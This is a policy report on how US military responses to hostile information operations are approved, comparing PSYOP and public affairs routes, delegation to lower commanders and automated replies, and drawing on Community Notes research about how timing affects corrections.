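# Delegating and automating military responses to information operations

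## How a military response to an information operation is approved

An information operation is an organised effort to shape what an audience believes or does. Those discussed here are mostly run by hostile states or groups. A response is any message or release meant to counter one, from a factual correction to a covert campaign. Armed forces run their responses through a chain of command, much as they do the use of weapons, so a unit that spots a hostile story and can write an answer may not have the authority to publish that answer. Some people propose reducing the resulting delay by giving lower commanders this authority or by letting software do part of the work.

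In a hypothetical case, a post begins to circulate one morning accusing American troops of shooting a family at a checkpoint in the country where they are serving. The story is false, and the local headquarters has patrol logs showing that no soldier was near the place. By noon, a small team at the headquarters has drafted a reply in the local language. The team may still have to wait while people keep sharing the post, because the approval authority (the formal power to let a message be produced or released) may belong to a commander several levels up, perhaps on another continent.

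How long the team waits for approval depends a good deal on the type of message. American rules, which are the best documented, separate psychological operations (PSYOP) from public affairs. PSYOP are planned messages to foreign audiences, meant to influence their emotions, reasoning and ultimately their behaviour. Public affairs is the military's open communication with the press and the public, at home and abroad, under its own name. The team would need different permissions to release its rebuttal as a press statement than as a local-language video for the young men of one district, even if the wording were much the same.

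In American official writing, an "information operation" has usually been something US forces do themselves. The Congressional Research Service (2023) gives the older list of its parts, which were psychological operations (PSYOP), electronic warfare, deception, operations security and computer network operations. It also records that PSYOP became "military information support operations" (MISO) in 2010. The old name returned in December 2025, but most of the rules date from the years between and use MISO for the same activity.

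Attribution means whether and when the sender of a message openly identifies itself. Public affairs always identifies itself, but a PSYOP message may be attributed to the United States immediately, later, or never, depending on what the approving official has allowed.

The Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016) notes that US doctrine has no fixed definition of authority. (The J7 is the directorate that handles training and doctrine for the Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer.) The paper treats authority as the power to take an action together with the restrictions on it, the "left and right limits" within which a commander may act. When a superior delegates approval authority, a lower commander may use it within stated limits, and the superior stays responsible. Some authority cannot be delegated. A combatant commander,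 who heads one of the top-level US headquarters responsible for a region or a function, may delegate operational control of units to subordinates but not the full command authority that the law attaches to the post.

The philosophy behind military delegation is mission command, in which a superior states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. The Joint Staff J7's *Mission Command* (2020) advises commanders to share their understanding and intent and then "decentralize to the point of being uncomfortable". It argues that the people closest to a problem often understand it best, and that headquarters lose speed when they hold on to decisions. It also says that commanders should specify who may accept which risks, may trust some subordinates with more than others, and must still do their own planning. This guidance is not specific to messaging,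 and the rules for PSYOP follow mission command only in part.

### The approval chain for psychological operations

The fullest public account of those rules is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-13.2*, a manual for all the US services that replaced an edition of January 2010. It begins well before anyone writes a message, with a document called a programme. Planners at a combatant command draft it. At a minimum it sets out:

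- the objectives and the foreign audiences
- themes to stress and themes to avoid
- the kind of attribution
- the means of getting messages out
- who may approve individual messages

The standard format also covers any off-limits audiences, the chance that a message will reach people outside the intended audience, and the risk to the US government if the plan goes ahead.

The draft goes to the Joint Staff and then to an assistant secretary of defense, whose office reviews it and consults other departments. The secretary of defense or the under secretary for policy then gives final approval, but the manual is inconsistent about which of them does so. Under one passage, the secretary approves programmes submitted as part of a commander's campaign plan or operation plan, and the under secretary approves those submitted separately. Another passage requires the under secretary's approval for all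 peacetime programmes, even though the manual also calls for peacetime activities to be part of the campaign plan. In both cases, a civilian official in the Pentagon decides the subjects, the audiences and whose name the message carries.

Only the original approver may change a programme. If the existing programme already covers the audience and theme of the checkpoint story, the team's reply needs approval only as a message. Otherwise, somebody has to take an amendment back to Washington. A separate instruction from the chairman contains ready-made programmes for foreseeable missions, including civilian evacuations, counterdrug work, interceptions at sea and disaster relief, so a headquarters sent on one of these at short notice has a programme to start from.

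Permission to begin an approved programme comes in an execute order, which the chairman issues with the secretary's approval. The order also names the people who may approve messages. The secretary typically delegates this power to the regional combatant commander, who may pass it further down, case by case, as the order specifies. Lower commanders can be given the power to approve a "series", meaning all the messages and actions aimed at one audience for one narrow objective. The manual's example is a campaign to get people to report crime by telephone, with wanted posters, cards carrying the number, radio spots and direct appeals to community leaders. A lower commander with series approval could release all of these, but could not add a new audience or objective. The order can also reserve sensitive content for particular levels of command, or allow only certain means of delivery.

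In JP 3-13.2, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also state more broadly that the combatant commander delegates approval to "the lowest practical level" within the secretary's guidance. The commander who receives this authority then owns the approval process and should keep it free of needless staff reviews. This does not fit easily with case-by-case delegation, and it is unclear whether local approval is the norm or an exception that somebody must request. The answer depends on the wording of each execute order, and these orders are rarely public. The manual also allows that some considerations may keep control "at high national levels".

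An officer can command the troops who write the messages without having the power to approve them. Under the manual's rule for coalitions, when a foreign officer has operational control of American PSYOP troops to produce multinational messages, the American regional commander keeps the power of approval. That commander may delegate it to the senior US officer in the operation, or to the foreign officer if the secretary of defense agrees.

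Specialists in the PSYOP unit study the audience, design the series, choose the media and draft the products, which they should test on people for comprehension and acceptance. Officers and non-commissioned officers then review the series, and the unit's commander is the first to sign it. Next, it goes through the staff sections of each higher headquarters, where an action officer is responsible for moving it along, until it reaches whoever holds final authority. This may be the combatant command or the commander of a combat formation in the field. Media production is not allowed to start until the series is approved. In the checkpoint case, the team can therefore have a script at noon but should not yet have a video.

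The approval chain can be short. In Afghanistan, the PSYOP task force got its guidance and product approvals directly from the deputy chief of staff of the US headquarters in the country. In one of the manual's case studies, the task force diverted an aircraft from a routine broadcast over eastern Afghanistan to help troops under attack. The aircraft broadcast a message on the attackers' command frequency, and the insurgents, who could no longer talk to each other, withdrew. The case shows that a PSYOP asset can change task during a fight, but it is poor evidence about persuasion, since the insurgents seem to have withdrawn mainly because the broadcast blocked their radio channel.

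A case from Guatemala comes closer to answering a hostile story. In June and July 2012, a five-person team, with three Marines, helped plan and develop five radio messages about a joint operation against drug traffickers. The messages explained that the two governments were working together, and indirectly answered propaganda that American forces had come to invade. The manual reports positive effects within weeks, including less propaganda against the United States. However, it credits the account only to "various sources" and describes no comparison that would separate the effect of the messages from that of the operation itself. The case is still useful for showing the pace of the process, which suits a campaign lasting a season, with time to study an audience and write for it. A team has much less time to answer a rumour spreading by phone.

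### Where embassies and other departments come in

Other parts of the government enter the process early, when the assistant secretary's office circulates a draft programme. The manual's list of departments and agencies to consult includes State, Justice, Homeland Security and Commerce, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Drug Enforcement Administration. Regional headquarters also have a coordination group in which civilian agencies comment on plans, but the group cannot approve or veto a plan.

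The ambassador has more say within the country itself. In peacetime the chief of mission, normally the ambassador, oversees the work of all US agencies there and may restrict PSYOP in particular countries or areas. The campaign plan or the programme states when the ambassador must agree before a message goes out. PSYOP troops at an embassy remain under military command, however, so both the ambassador and the military have authority there.

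A State Department cable of February 2025, reprinted in the Joint Staff J7's *Introduction and Course Overview* for newly promoted generals and admirals, sets out how an ambassador's authority relates to a combatant commander's. Ambassadors direct all executive branch activity in their country, with a few exemptions, including the activity of people under a combatant commander. The ambassador and commander must keep each other informed and coordinate where their interests overlap. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the secretary of state and the secretary of defense. The cable was interim guidance, pending a letter of instruction from the president. Under it, an ambassador's control over a given message depends less on rank than on what the programme requires. A serious dispute over the checkpoint reply could go to both secretaries, by which time the reply would probably be useless.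 A 2019 order, discussed below, let commanders bypass the State Department rather than wait for diplomats to agree.

### Why the public affairs route is quicker

A public affairs officer in the same headquarters is better placed to get approval. *JP 3-61*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 public affairs manual, makes this officer the commander's principal spokesperson and a member of the commander's personal staff. It requires that the officer have the authority to release information rapidly within department policy. It also treats public affairs as a responsibility of command that should not be placed under another staff section. In practice, the spokesperson therefore works close to the person who can approve a response.

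The content is also simpler. Public affairs gives facts to any audience under the sender's name, so staff don't have to clear a list of target audiences, design a series or argue about attribution. If a statement says that no patrol was at the checkpoint and gives the time and place, staff must check it for accuracy and for anything that would endanger troops or expose personal details.

The manual also urges officers to act quickly. It says that the side that speaks first often frames the debate, and that people may dismiss later information that contradicts their first impression. It therefore advises commanders to accept some risk to get accurate information out in time, even when it reflects badly on them. It suggests using aerial pictures taken after an engagement to rebut false claims of civilian deaths, a situation close to the checkpoint case. It also drops the older practice of ignoring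 outlandish accusations for fear of drawing attention to them, because it says such stories can now persist without a response.

Public affairs therefore appears to be quicker by design, but this is an inference from the two sets of rules. Neither manual's account of its process gives a typical approval time, and a nervous commander can delay a press release as long as anything else. Public affairs staff must also coordinate with the planners of other information activities so that the messages agree.

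The military still uses the slower route, PSYOP, because it can do things a public statement cannot. Reporters will read a statement from a foreign army, but the people sharing the post may not see it or may not believe it. PSYOP can choose its audience, work through local media and local voices, and delay disclosing that a message is American. These features also explain why it needs more signatures. Under US law, an activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role is covert action and needs a formal finding by the president, unless it is a traditional military activity. (The discussion of accountability covers a later statute on clandestine military messaging.) PSYOP is also by definition for foreign audiences, and a message posted on the open internet for one foreign district can reach people in the United States.

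### What has changed since

Two later changes could have altered this picture. The first is Joint Publication 3-04, *Information in Joint Operations*, which the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-13* (2023) dates to 14 September 2022. It covers more than messaging. The term used in this period is "operations in the information environment". A joint publication quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils new strategy for operating in the information environment* (2023) defines these operations to include informing audiences, influencing foreign actors, attacking their information systems and protecting friendly ones. A study guide from the commercial publisher The Lightning Press, which draws on JP 3-04 and an Army companion to it, treats public affairs, PSYOP, deception, cyberspace operations and electronic warfare as capabilities that planners use together.

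This changes how a staff thinks about information and may well lead it to involve a PSYOP officer earlier, but it does not in itself change who approves a response. In February 2023 the Air Force's page still listed 3-13.2 as a separate publication, though by then only holders of a military access card could open it. The public text may therefore not be the latest version.

The second change is to the name. On 2 December 2025 the secretary signed the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025), a one-page memorandum from what was known only as the Department of Defense until that autumn. It restores the term "PSYOP" with immediate effect, on the grounds that the old term is clearer, fits the department's branding, and supports the secretary's aims of restoring deterrence and reviving a "warrior ethos". It keeps the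 definition almost word for word and makes the two terms interchangeable wherever older statutes use "MISO". It does not address who may approve a message.

The memorandum's order to revise the department's governing instruction on the subject, which dates from June 2016, could matter more. The order, given to the under secretary for policy, asks only for consistency with the new name, but an official who reopens an instruction can change more than its title. The whole change was to be complete by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year. It is unconfirmed whether the revised instruction has come out. Even if it has, outsiders might not learn much, because the 2016 version, the Department of Defense's *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)* (2016), is a controlled document that the department does not post publicly. The levels of approval in JP 3-13.2 remain the best public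 description, though the current rules may differ in detail.

Pressure for a faster process has been building. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology* reports that General Bryan Fenton, then head of US Special Operations Command, told lawmakers in 2025 that the military had to improve its information operations, and gave the wider national security apparatus an "F". The Army is merging its PSYOP and information operations specialists into one branch, according to *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* (2026), which Major George Wasickanin, a public affairs officer, wrote in a personal capacity. A new course, whose first 44 students graduated in April 2026, trains specialists to support corps and divisions, the Army's large field formations, and to use artificial intelligence to produce options quickly. However,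 the headquarters they join may still have to send drafts up the chain of command for approval.

### Two proposals for a faster answer

Delegation downwards would give that signature to a commander nearer the event. In the checkpoint case, the local commander would read the noon draft, check it against limits a superior had set beforehand, and release it. A person would still judge every message, but it would be a different person with different information. A local commander knows the patrol logs and the district, but probably knows less about negotiations under way in the capital. American doctrine already includes the principle of delegation, so the argument is over how far down to delegate and for which messages.

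Automation would change how much a person has to judge. An automated reply is one that software writes, selects or posts, with or without prior human approval. A human in the loop approves each reply before release, while a human on the loop watches replies that go out by default and can stop them. Software might detect the checkpoint post within minutes, match it to facts that the headquarters has already cleared, and either send a draft to an officer or publish it. JP 3-13.2 has no rule for this. Under that publication, planners should point out gaps in policy when a new medium or means of delivery appears, so that their superiors can authorise it, and an account that replies automatically would seem to be such a case.

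A military could adopt either proposal without the other. A division commander could have full authority to approve replies and use no software beyond a word processor. A combatant command could use a program to draft replies but keep all approval authority for itself. If a military adopted both proposals, a local commander might approve a set of rules in the morning, and by evening software might have used them to answer hundreds of posts that the commander had not read.

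## How quickly a response must come to matter

Delegation and automation both save time but reduce oversight, so using them makes sense only if a response loses much of its value during the hours that approval takes. General Glen VanHerck, then head of US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, argued in 2021 that it does. Lopez, in *Low-Level Commanders Need Authority to Counter Information Operations, Northcom Leader Says*, reports VanHerck's description of plans that go from a combatant commander to the Pentagon and may then involve the National Security Council and the White House. VanHerck called this very slow, because "in about 12 hours to 24 hours in the information space, you're irrelevant". In August of that year, according to Breaking Defense's *‘We’re Getting Our Rear End Handed To Us’ In Information Space*, he complained that even a tweet "flows up for approval"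 and wanted leaders to give guidance beforehand so that staff could act almost at once.

VanHerck offered no data for the figure of 12 to 24 hours, which is the judgment of a commander who knew the approval process first-hand and was arguing for a change to it. Vice Admiral Jeffrey Trussler, then the Navy's senior information warfare officer, had similarly warned in November 2020 that "windows of opportunity might be very short", as quoted in C4ISRNET's *When information moves fast, who has time to make a decision?* But he was speaking about information warfare in general, including the radio spectrum, and gave no number of hours. VanHerck's figure also combines two claims. People may stop looking at a story within a day, and a response may stop doing any good by then, but the second does not follow from the first.

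### Operation Valhalla

Operation Valhalla is a common example of the harm a slow response can do. On the evening of 26 March 2006, American special forces and Iraqi troops raided a compound in Baghdad. Stars and Stripes' *Conflicting stories reported in deadly raid near Baghdad* (2006) gives the US version, in which the troops came under fire and the Iraqi forces killed 16 suspected insurgents, detained 18 people, found a weapons cache and freed a hostage.

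*How disinformation shut down US special operators* reports that after the troops left, somebody removed the weapons and rearranged the bodies to look like men murdered at prayer. The insurgents then put photographs online with a press release accusing US soldiers of entering a mosque and killing worshippers. Colonel Kenneth Tovo, the group commander, later recalled that this story was "out on the wires before the assault force was back at the compound". Protests and suicide bombings followed over the following days. The Army kept the unit off operations for 30 days while it investigated, even though the soldiers' helmet cameras had recorded the raid.

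GAO's *Information Environment* (2022) recounts the case, and an article from the Marine Corps Association describes it as a manipulated story that put a special forces battalion out of action. The case is good evidence that a hostile account can appear in the time it takes soldiers to drive home, but weaker evidence that a faster American reply would have changed the outcome.

The Americans soon responded, and Stars and Stripes was quoting a military statement from Baghdad by Tuesday 28 March. But the rival account also had sources other than the insurgents. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iraqi Police Say U.S.-Led Raid Kills at Least 17 at Shiite Mosque*, an Iraqi police official describes the dead as worshippers, and Iraqi state television showed the bodies laid out in what looked like a prayer room. An American denial on Sunday night would have had to compete with both. The 30-day halt was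 the Army's own decision, and an accusation that serious might have led to an investigation whatever the spokesperson had said. Releasing the helmet-camera footage early would probably have helped more than issuing an early denial. The unrest in the following days also shows that people were still paying attention well after VanHerck's limit had passed.

### How fast a post loses its audience

If the number of views a post has yet to receive halves every *h* hours, the share of its views still to come after *t* hours is 2^(−t/h). When *h* is 6, a reply after 2 hours comes before 79% of the views, compared with 25% after 12 hours and 6% after 24 hours.

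The result depends heavily on *h*. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, measured *h* soon after Twitter, now X, began to publish view counts. They repeatedly collected the view counts of about 5,000 tweets over eleven hours and again after 24 hours, and recorded how long each tweet took to reach half its 24-hour total. The median was 79.5 minutes and the mean 131.6 minutes. In a larger sample followed for about half an hour, views per second peaked on average 72 seconds after posting.

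| Delay before the reply | Views still to come if *h* is 6 hours | Views still to come if *h* is 79.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 79% | 35% |
| 5 hours | 56% | 7% |
| 8 hours | 40% | 1.5% |
| 12 hours | 25% | 0.2% |
| 24 hours | 6% | less than 0.001% |

With the shorter half-life, VanHerck's estimate looks generous. A team that took two hours to respond would miss about two thirds of the audience, and one that took twelve would miss nearly all of it. An approval chain that includes a human could do little about such a post unless the human had approved the response in advance.

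But most of the tweets in this research were ones no military would bother to answer. Pfeffer and colleagues collected every tweet posted in randomly chosen seconds, except retweets. In the larger sample, the median tweet had seven views after about half an hour, and only about one in 200 had more than 1,000 views. A false story that worries a headquarters has usually spread much further, often because people are still passing it on.

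Views also last longer than the halving formula predicts. Pfeffer and colleagues found that the flow of new views falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, so total views follow a logarithmic curve. With the same 79.5-minute half-life, this curve leaves 43% of the first day's views still to come after 2 hours and 12% after 12 hours. The 12-hour figure is about sixty times what the formula gives. Between the end of day one and the end of day three, about a third of the tweets gained more than 10% in views, while nearly another third gained none. The formula is therefore a rough guide for the first few hours but underestimates the views still to come over the next day.

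### What Community Notes show about late replies

Community Notes, X's system for attaching corrections to posts, provides better evidence about misleading posts. Volunteers write a note, other volunteers rate it, and X displays it under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Like a military reply, a note must be drafted and then approved, and X publishes the times of both steps.

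*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, reports that a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post has typically reached 80% of its total audience. With a fifth of the audience left after 15 hours, the formula gives an *h* of about 6.5 hours. This rough calculation from two averages suggests that six hours is a fair working figure for posts that attract corrections, and that 80 minutes is much too short. The review also cites a finding that only 13.5% of the notes rated helpful were in place by the time the post had reached its half-life.

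Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated how much the delay reduces a note's effect. They tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note, 6,757 of which eventually had one displayed. They compared each of these 6,757 posts with a weighted mix of posts that never had a note displayed but whose views, likes, replies and reposts had followed the same path until the note appeared. The difference after that point is their estimate of the note's effect.

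Once a note was in place, it reduced further reposts by 46.1% and further views by 13.5%. Over the whole life of the post, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%, because much of the spread had already happened. Slaughter and colleagues divided the posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear. The last column shows the share of reposts still to come when the note appeared, calculated by dividing the reduction in all reposts by the reduction in later reposts.

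| When the note appeared | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts | Reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours after the post | 49.6% | 24.9% | about 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | about 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | about 11% |
| 47 hours or more | 6.2% | 0.1% | about 2% |

VanHerck's window of 12 to 24 hours matches the second row of the table almost exactly. A note that arrived then still mattered. It prevented about one repost in eight, half the benefit of an earlier note. The benefit was small by the second day and nearly gone after that. VanHerck was right that a response loses value with delay, but for these posts 24 hours is a better estimate than 12 of when it becomes irrelevant.

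The researchers warn that the comparison between groups shows only an association, since posts that get notes late may differ in other ways from posts that get them early. For example, a post that still attracts raters after a day may have an unusually durable audience. The table counts reposts, and the same notes reduced views much less. A Community Note also sits directly under the post, so later viewers are very likely to see it. A headquarters replying from its own account would reach fewer of those people, so its reply would probably have less effect, however quickly it came.

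Very late responses may do some harm. Slaughter and colleagues estimated that when a note arrived after 47 hours, later views of the post rose by 13.6% and later replies by 27%, and they suggest that the note drew attention to a stale post. Likes and reposts did not rise, so the extra viewers were not obviously endorsing it. Posts with few reposts before a note also often showed small increases afterward. An officer whose response is late may therefore do better not to publish it if hardly anyone is still sharing the story.

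### Where the hours go

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 health-related notes. The median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and voting took another 7.2 hours. But 87.9% of the notes never got enough votes for a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026), also on health notes, separates the same two delays and points out that writing notes faster does not shorten the wait for a verdict afterward.

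Adding the two medians gives about 17.6 hours (an approximation, since medians do not strictly add up), and by the formula, with an *h* of 6, only 13% of the audience remains by then. If the note took no time to write, 44% would remain after the 7.2 hours of voting. If the vote were instant and the writing as slow as before, 30% would remain. Software that drafts quickly could therefore be worth having for a military even if the approval process stayed the same, provided that drafting is the slower part. In the checkpoint case, approval is slower, since the team has its draft by noon and spends the rest of the day waiting for a signature.

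Ordinary users are much faster than either process. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.4% of misleading posts had at least one fact-checking comment before anyone created a note. By the median time of a note's creation, the typical post had about 15 such comments. An official answer is therefore rarely the first one. But the comments are scattered among other replies and have no official standing, so they don't replace a correction that every reader sees. If a headquarters has already published its patrol times or photographs, early commenters can link to them, and the headquarters doesn't have to approve each reply.

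### Reasons to take longer

The best-known experiment on the timing of corrections, *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021), does not support rushing to get a correction out first. Participants read true and false headlines with "true" or "false" labels shown before, during or after each headline, and judged the headlines again a week later. Labels shown just after the headline reduced mistakes by 25.3%, and labels shown with it reduced them by 8.6%, according to MIT News. Labels shown first made little difference, with results ranging from a 5.7% reduction in mistakes to a 6.6% increase.

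This is encouraging for anyone who has to answer a story that people have already read. But participants in the "after" condition saw the label immediately after the headline, so the experiment does not show what happens when a correction comes twelve hours later. Everyone who saw the headline also saw the label, whereas on a social network many people who saw the checkpoint post at breakfast will never see the reply. The result therefore weakens the case for warning people in advance with a bare label, but provides little evidence about whether a commander can wait until evening to respond.

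How quickly a response must come also depends on the medium. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) followed YouTube videos on controversial topics, and the tweets about them, for 120 days, and measured half-lives in days rather than minutes. Tweets about a video tended to stop fairly soon, but the videos were usually still getting views near the end of the period. A false documentary on YouTube may therefore leave more time for a careful rebuttal than a false post on X.

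Hostile states also tend to repeat themselves. Suppose that a campaign makes the same accusation in a new post every day for 30 days, that each post has the same audience, and that *h* is 6 hours. An answer ready after one day misses about 94% of the first post's views but can meet all the later posts on time, so it misses only about 3% of the campaign's total views. An answer that takes three days misses about 10%. These figures assume that the answer reaches the people who see the later posts, which is a large assumption, but they show why taking a few days for research and testing may do little harm when a campaign is long. The radio messages in Guatemala were part of a slower campaign like this.

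A fast statement may also be false. Cori Dauber, a professor of communication who was then a visiting researcher at the Army War College, considers this the quickest way to lose credibility. In *YouTube War*, Dauber (2009) strongly favours speed but accepts that a military that does not know the truth must investigate, because nothing does more damage than having to reverse a public position. In the checkpoint case, the patrol logs may be complete for the local brigade but omit a visiting special forces team. If a spokesperson denies the shooting at noon and a video of that team appears at six, people have a reason to disbelieve the next denial.

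The acceptable risk of error depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose again that *h* is 6, that a true reply is worth as much as the share of the audience it precedes, and that ten more hours of checking would catch any mistake. Replying after 2 hours instead of 12 then gains 54 percentage points of audience. If a false denial does five times as much harm as a true one seen by the whole audience does good, replying early is better as long as the chance of error is below about 9%. If the harm is twenty times as great, the limit falls to about 3%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the harms, but they suggest that an officer should answer quickly when the records are solid and that even modest doubt can justify waiting.

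As a middle course, Dauber argues that spokespeople should be free to speak in probabilities, for example by saying that they do not believe a claim but are still checking. This gives journalists something to print and can remain defensible if a correction follows. She objects to the stock phrase "under investigation" because it puts off a real answer indefinitely and makes listeners wonder why the military needs an investigation if the charge is false. When an investigation is necessary, she wants it finished while the story is still in the news, because newspapers put the accusation on the front page and the finding that clears the soldiers far inside.

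### Saving time without moving the decision

A military can prepare some responses before a hostile story appears. During a search for two kidnapped American soldiers in Iraq in 2007, the Army obtained an insurgent video of the men's identity cards. According to Dauber, the insurgents were certain to release it, yet the Army did not respond until they did. In Afghanistan in December 2008, after a suicide bomber had killed several children, the military released surveillance footage that showed the bomber detonating the device in plain view of them. The insurgents then had to explain themselves. This response required footage and the foresight to use it, but no unusual powers of approval.

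Dauber makes a similar comparison with Israel. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, a private group supported by the Israeli military published a detailed rebuttal of Hezbollah's claims about civilian casualties, but it came out five months late. When Israel began operations in Gaza two years later, its military regularly gave footage to the press and posted it on its own YouTube channel. Dauber's evidence that this helped is mostly that American television used the pictures, which does not show that viewers believed them. She also suggests that every American unit should film its operations to have a record for answering false claims, but reports serious resistance from military personnel, including public affairs staff.

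Another option is to keep every approval but cut the time that drafts spend waiting between them. Peraton's *Speed, AI, and The Platform That Makes It Operational* (2026) claims that this could take an information operation from first alert to an order to act in two to eight hours. Peraton is a defence contractor describing its own platform, but Chris Stangle, the employee who wrote the paper, knows the process, having commanded the Army's 4th Psychological Operations Group.

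Stangle blames most of the delay on five faults:

- no one clearly owns the task
- reviewers receive the packet one after another
- they have no agreed standard for reviewing it
- they have no method for weighing risk, so every worry becomes a reason to wait
- packets arrive incomplete and go back for more information

The proposed remedy is mainly for software to fill in the packet and send it to all reviewers at once, with deadlines, though a human must still approve every message before it goes out. In the timetable, the software detects a development and raises an alert within the first 30 minutes. By the second hour it has filled in a draft packet for a human author to refine. Legal, intelligence, PSYOP and public affairs reviewers then work on it at the same time until the fourth hour. The software spends the next hour finishing a distribution plan, and between the fifth and eighth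 hours the commander receives three options and decides.

If a headquarters could do this, the gain would be large. With an *h* of 6 hours, a reply after 8 hours comes before 40% of the remaining views, compared with 6% after a full day. But Peraton's timetable does not support the two-hour end of the claim, since the reviewers only receive the packet at the second hour and the commander decides at the fifth hour at the earliest. The timetable also ends at the order to act, so it leaves out the time needed to produce a video, and it does not allow for a message that needs an amended programme.

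The estimate also assumes that reviewers will be free when the packet arrives. Stangle expects each member of a team to handle ten to twenty operations at once, whereas a whole team now manages three to five. Lawyers and commanders would then have many more packets to read, and packets might wait for their review instead. Stangle gives no timings from real packets, so it is unclear how much of the present delay is waiting and how much is reading or argument. A headquarters could find out fairly easily by recording when each reviewer received a draft, opened it and signed it.

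## Deciding which responses lower commanders may approve

Even with faster reviews, a distant headquarters still gives final approval. Since 2019, several American officers have argued for giving that authority to lower commanders. Most argue that the military already trusts fairly junior people to use lethal force, so it should trust them with messages too.

### The case for delegation

Brigadier General Richard Angle, then deputy commander of Army Cyber Command, complained at a panel in Washington that it was often "easier to drop a bomb on somebody than to send them a leaflet" (Army Times, 2019). He wanted commanders on the ground to have "message release authority" and to use it much as they call in artillery to support their troops. He expected junior leaders to make mistakes and thought superiors had to "underwrite that risk" so that those junior leaders could keep working afterwards.

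A few weeks later, Angle's superior, Lieutenant General Stephen Fogarty, compared the time available for responding to propaganda with the "golden hour" that medical crews in Afghanistan had for getting a wounded soldier to hospital. According to Breaking Defense, he thought a response had more like a "golden five minutes", or perhaps 20 to 30 minutes. He believed Army Cyber Command needed no new legal powers to respond this quickly. Superiors only had to delegate the existing ones "to the lowest level practical", which the PSYOP manual already advises in almost the same words. Fogarty also objected that officers ask what could go wrong if they send a message, but forget that staying silent lets the adversary tell the story unopposed.

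Replying within five minutes is hard to justify, even though silence does harm. With the six-hour half-life used earlier, a reply after five minutes comes before 99% of the views, and a reply after half an hour comes before 94%. Those 25 minutes may be all the time an officer has to check the patrol log. In an example from the same article, a public affairs officer sees a false tweet about an American air strike on a hospital and rebuts it at once. But in October 2015 an American gunship did hit a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing 42 people, and an officer who had denied it within five minutes would have been wrong. The military changed its account of the attack over the following days.

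Major Andrew Caulk, an Air Force public affairs officer, made the most detailed argument for delegation in *An Information Warfare Framework for the Department of Defense* (2021). Troops in combat decide for themselves whether to shoot, under rules of engagement that set out when and against whom they may use force. Caulk argues that American forces would have been nearly useless even in wars as small as Iraq and Afghanistan if a regional headquarters had needed to make each of those decisions. In his view, competition over information needs even more delegation because it is far larger and more complex. Regional staffs cannot make that many decisions, he argues, and they see local facts only in summary. He would put each region's special operations command in charge of information.

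Caulk also gives a political reason for delegating approval. Some messages will go wrong no matter who approves them, and regional commanders can retract a subordinate's mistake more easily than their own. This may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle that a superior who delegates stays responsible.

In *Easier to Kill Than to Text* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Robert White, an Army information operations officer, proposes moving approval of messages further down, to colonels who command designated information units. He reasons that colonels who command brigades may already use lethal fires. In a comment under the article, David Maxwell, a retired special forces officer, recalls hearing much the same complaint as the one in the title from five PSYOP officers more than a decade ago.

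White also wants to move information specialists out of brigades and divisions and into units that serve a whole region. The colonel who approves messages would then be an expert but would not be at the scene. In the checkpoint case, the brigade whose logs disprove the story would still have to ask someone else for approval. White's model of success is the messaging around the American capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, but its public phase opened with an address by the president, so it is better evidence for central direction than for what colonels would achieve on their own.

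Major Chris Pabon, who has served as an information operations officer in an airborne division and a corps, makes the most specific request. In *Deterrence in the South China Sea Fails Without Information Authority* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Pabon asks combatant commanders to give Army corps and Marine expeditionary forces (the largest Marine formations) standing authority to inform and influence foreign audiences within set policy limits, without first asking the regional headquarters for approval.

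Pabon opens with an invented story in which a corps commander's superiors refuse for weeks to let him answer Chinese propaganda accusing American troops of atrocities. Months later, the host country asks the Americans to leave. The story has no names or dates, and Pabon later calls it a "vignette". The article's real example is from 2023, when the Philippine Coast Guard documented a Chinese laser directed at one of its vessels and published the evidence, which left Beijing reacting to the Philippine account. This example is a good argument for releasing one's own records quickly, which a public affairs officer can often do already, but it provides little evidence about whether a corps should run influence campaigns.

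Carmine Cicalese, a retired colonel who once headed the Army staff's cyberspace and information operations division, argues in *How to give the military's tactical information warriors a chance* (2019) that Russia and China try to influence whole countries, so the main contest is at the level of the combatant commands rather than at lower levels. Those commands have few means to take part in it. If that is right, delegation will help against rumours about a particular unit or place, but much less against a campaign that covers a region.

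### How far the comparison with lethal force holds

An artillery observer who calls for fire can get it within minutes, but only after a fire direction centre works out how to hit the target and a headquarters checks for friendly troops and protected sites nearby. Armies developed these steps over decades and rehearse them constantly. American forces also refer a strike to a more senior commander when they expect it to endanger many civilians. Authority to use lethal force is therefore graded by expected harm, and an officer who compares messages to artillery fire should want authority to send messages graded the same way.

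Nobody can confidently predict how far a message's effects will spread, the way people who fire a shell can estimate the area it will damage. In the checkpoint case, a video made for the young men of one district might annoy a neighbouring government, contradict what the ambassador told the foreign minister that morning, or reach Americans. Drone footage that clears the patrol could show an adversary how good the camera is and where the aircraft flies. A local commander may not know about any of these problems. Caulk concedes much of this, writing that an adversary can always turn a message back on its sender and that the State Department leads American policy in each country.

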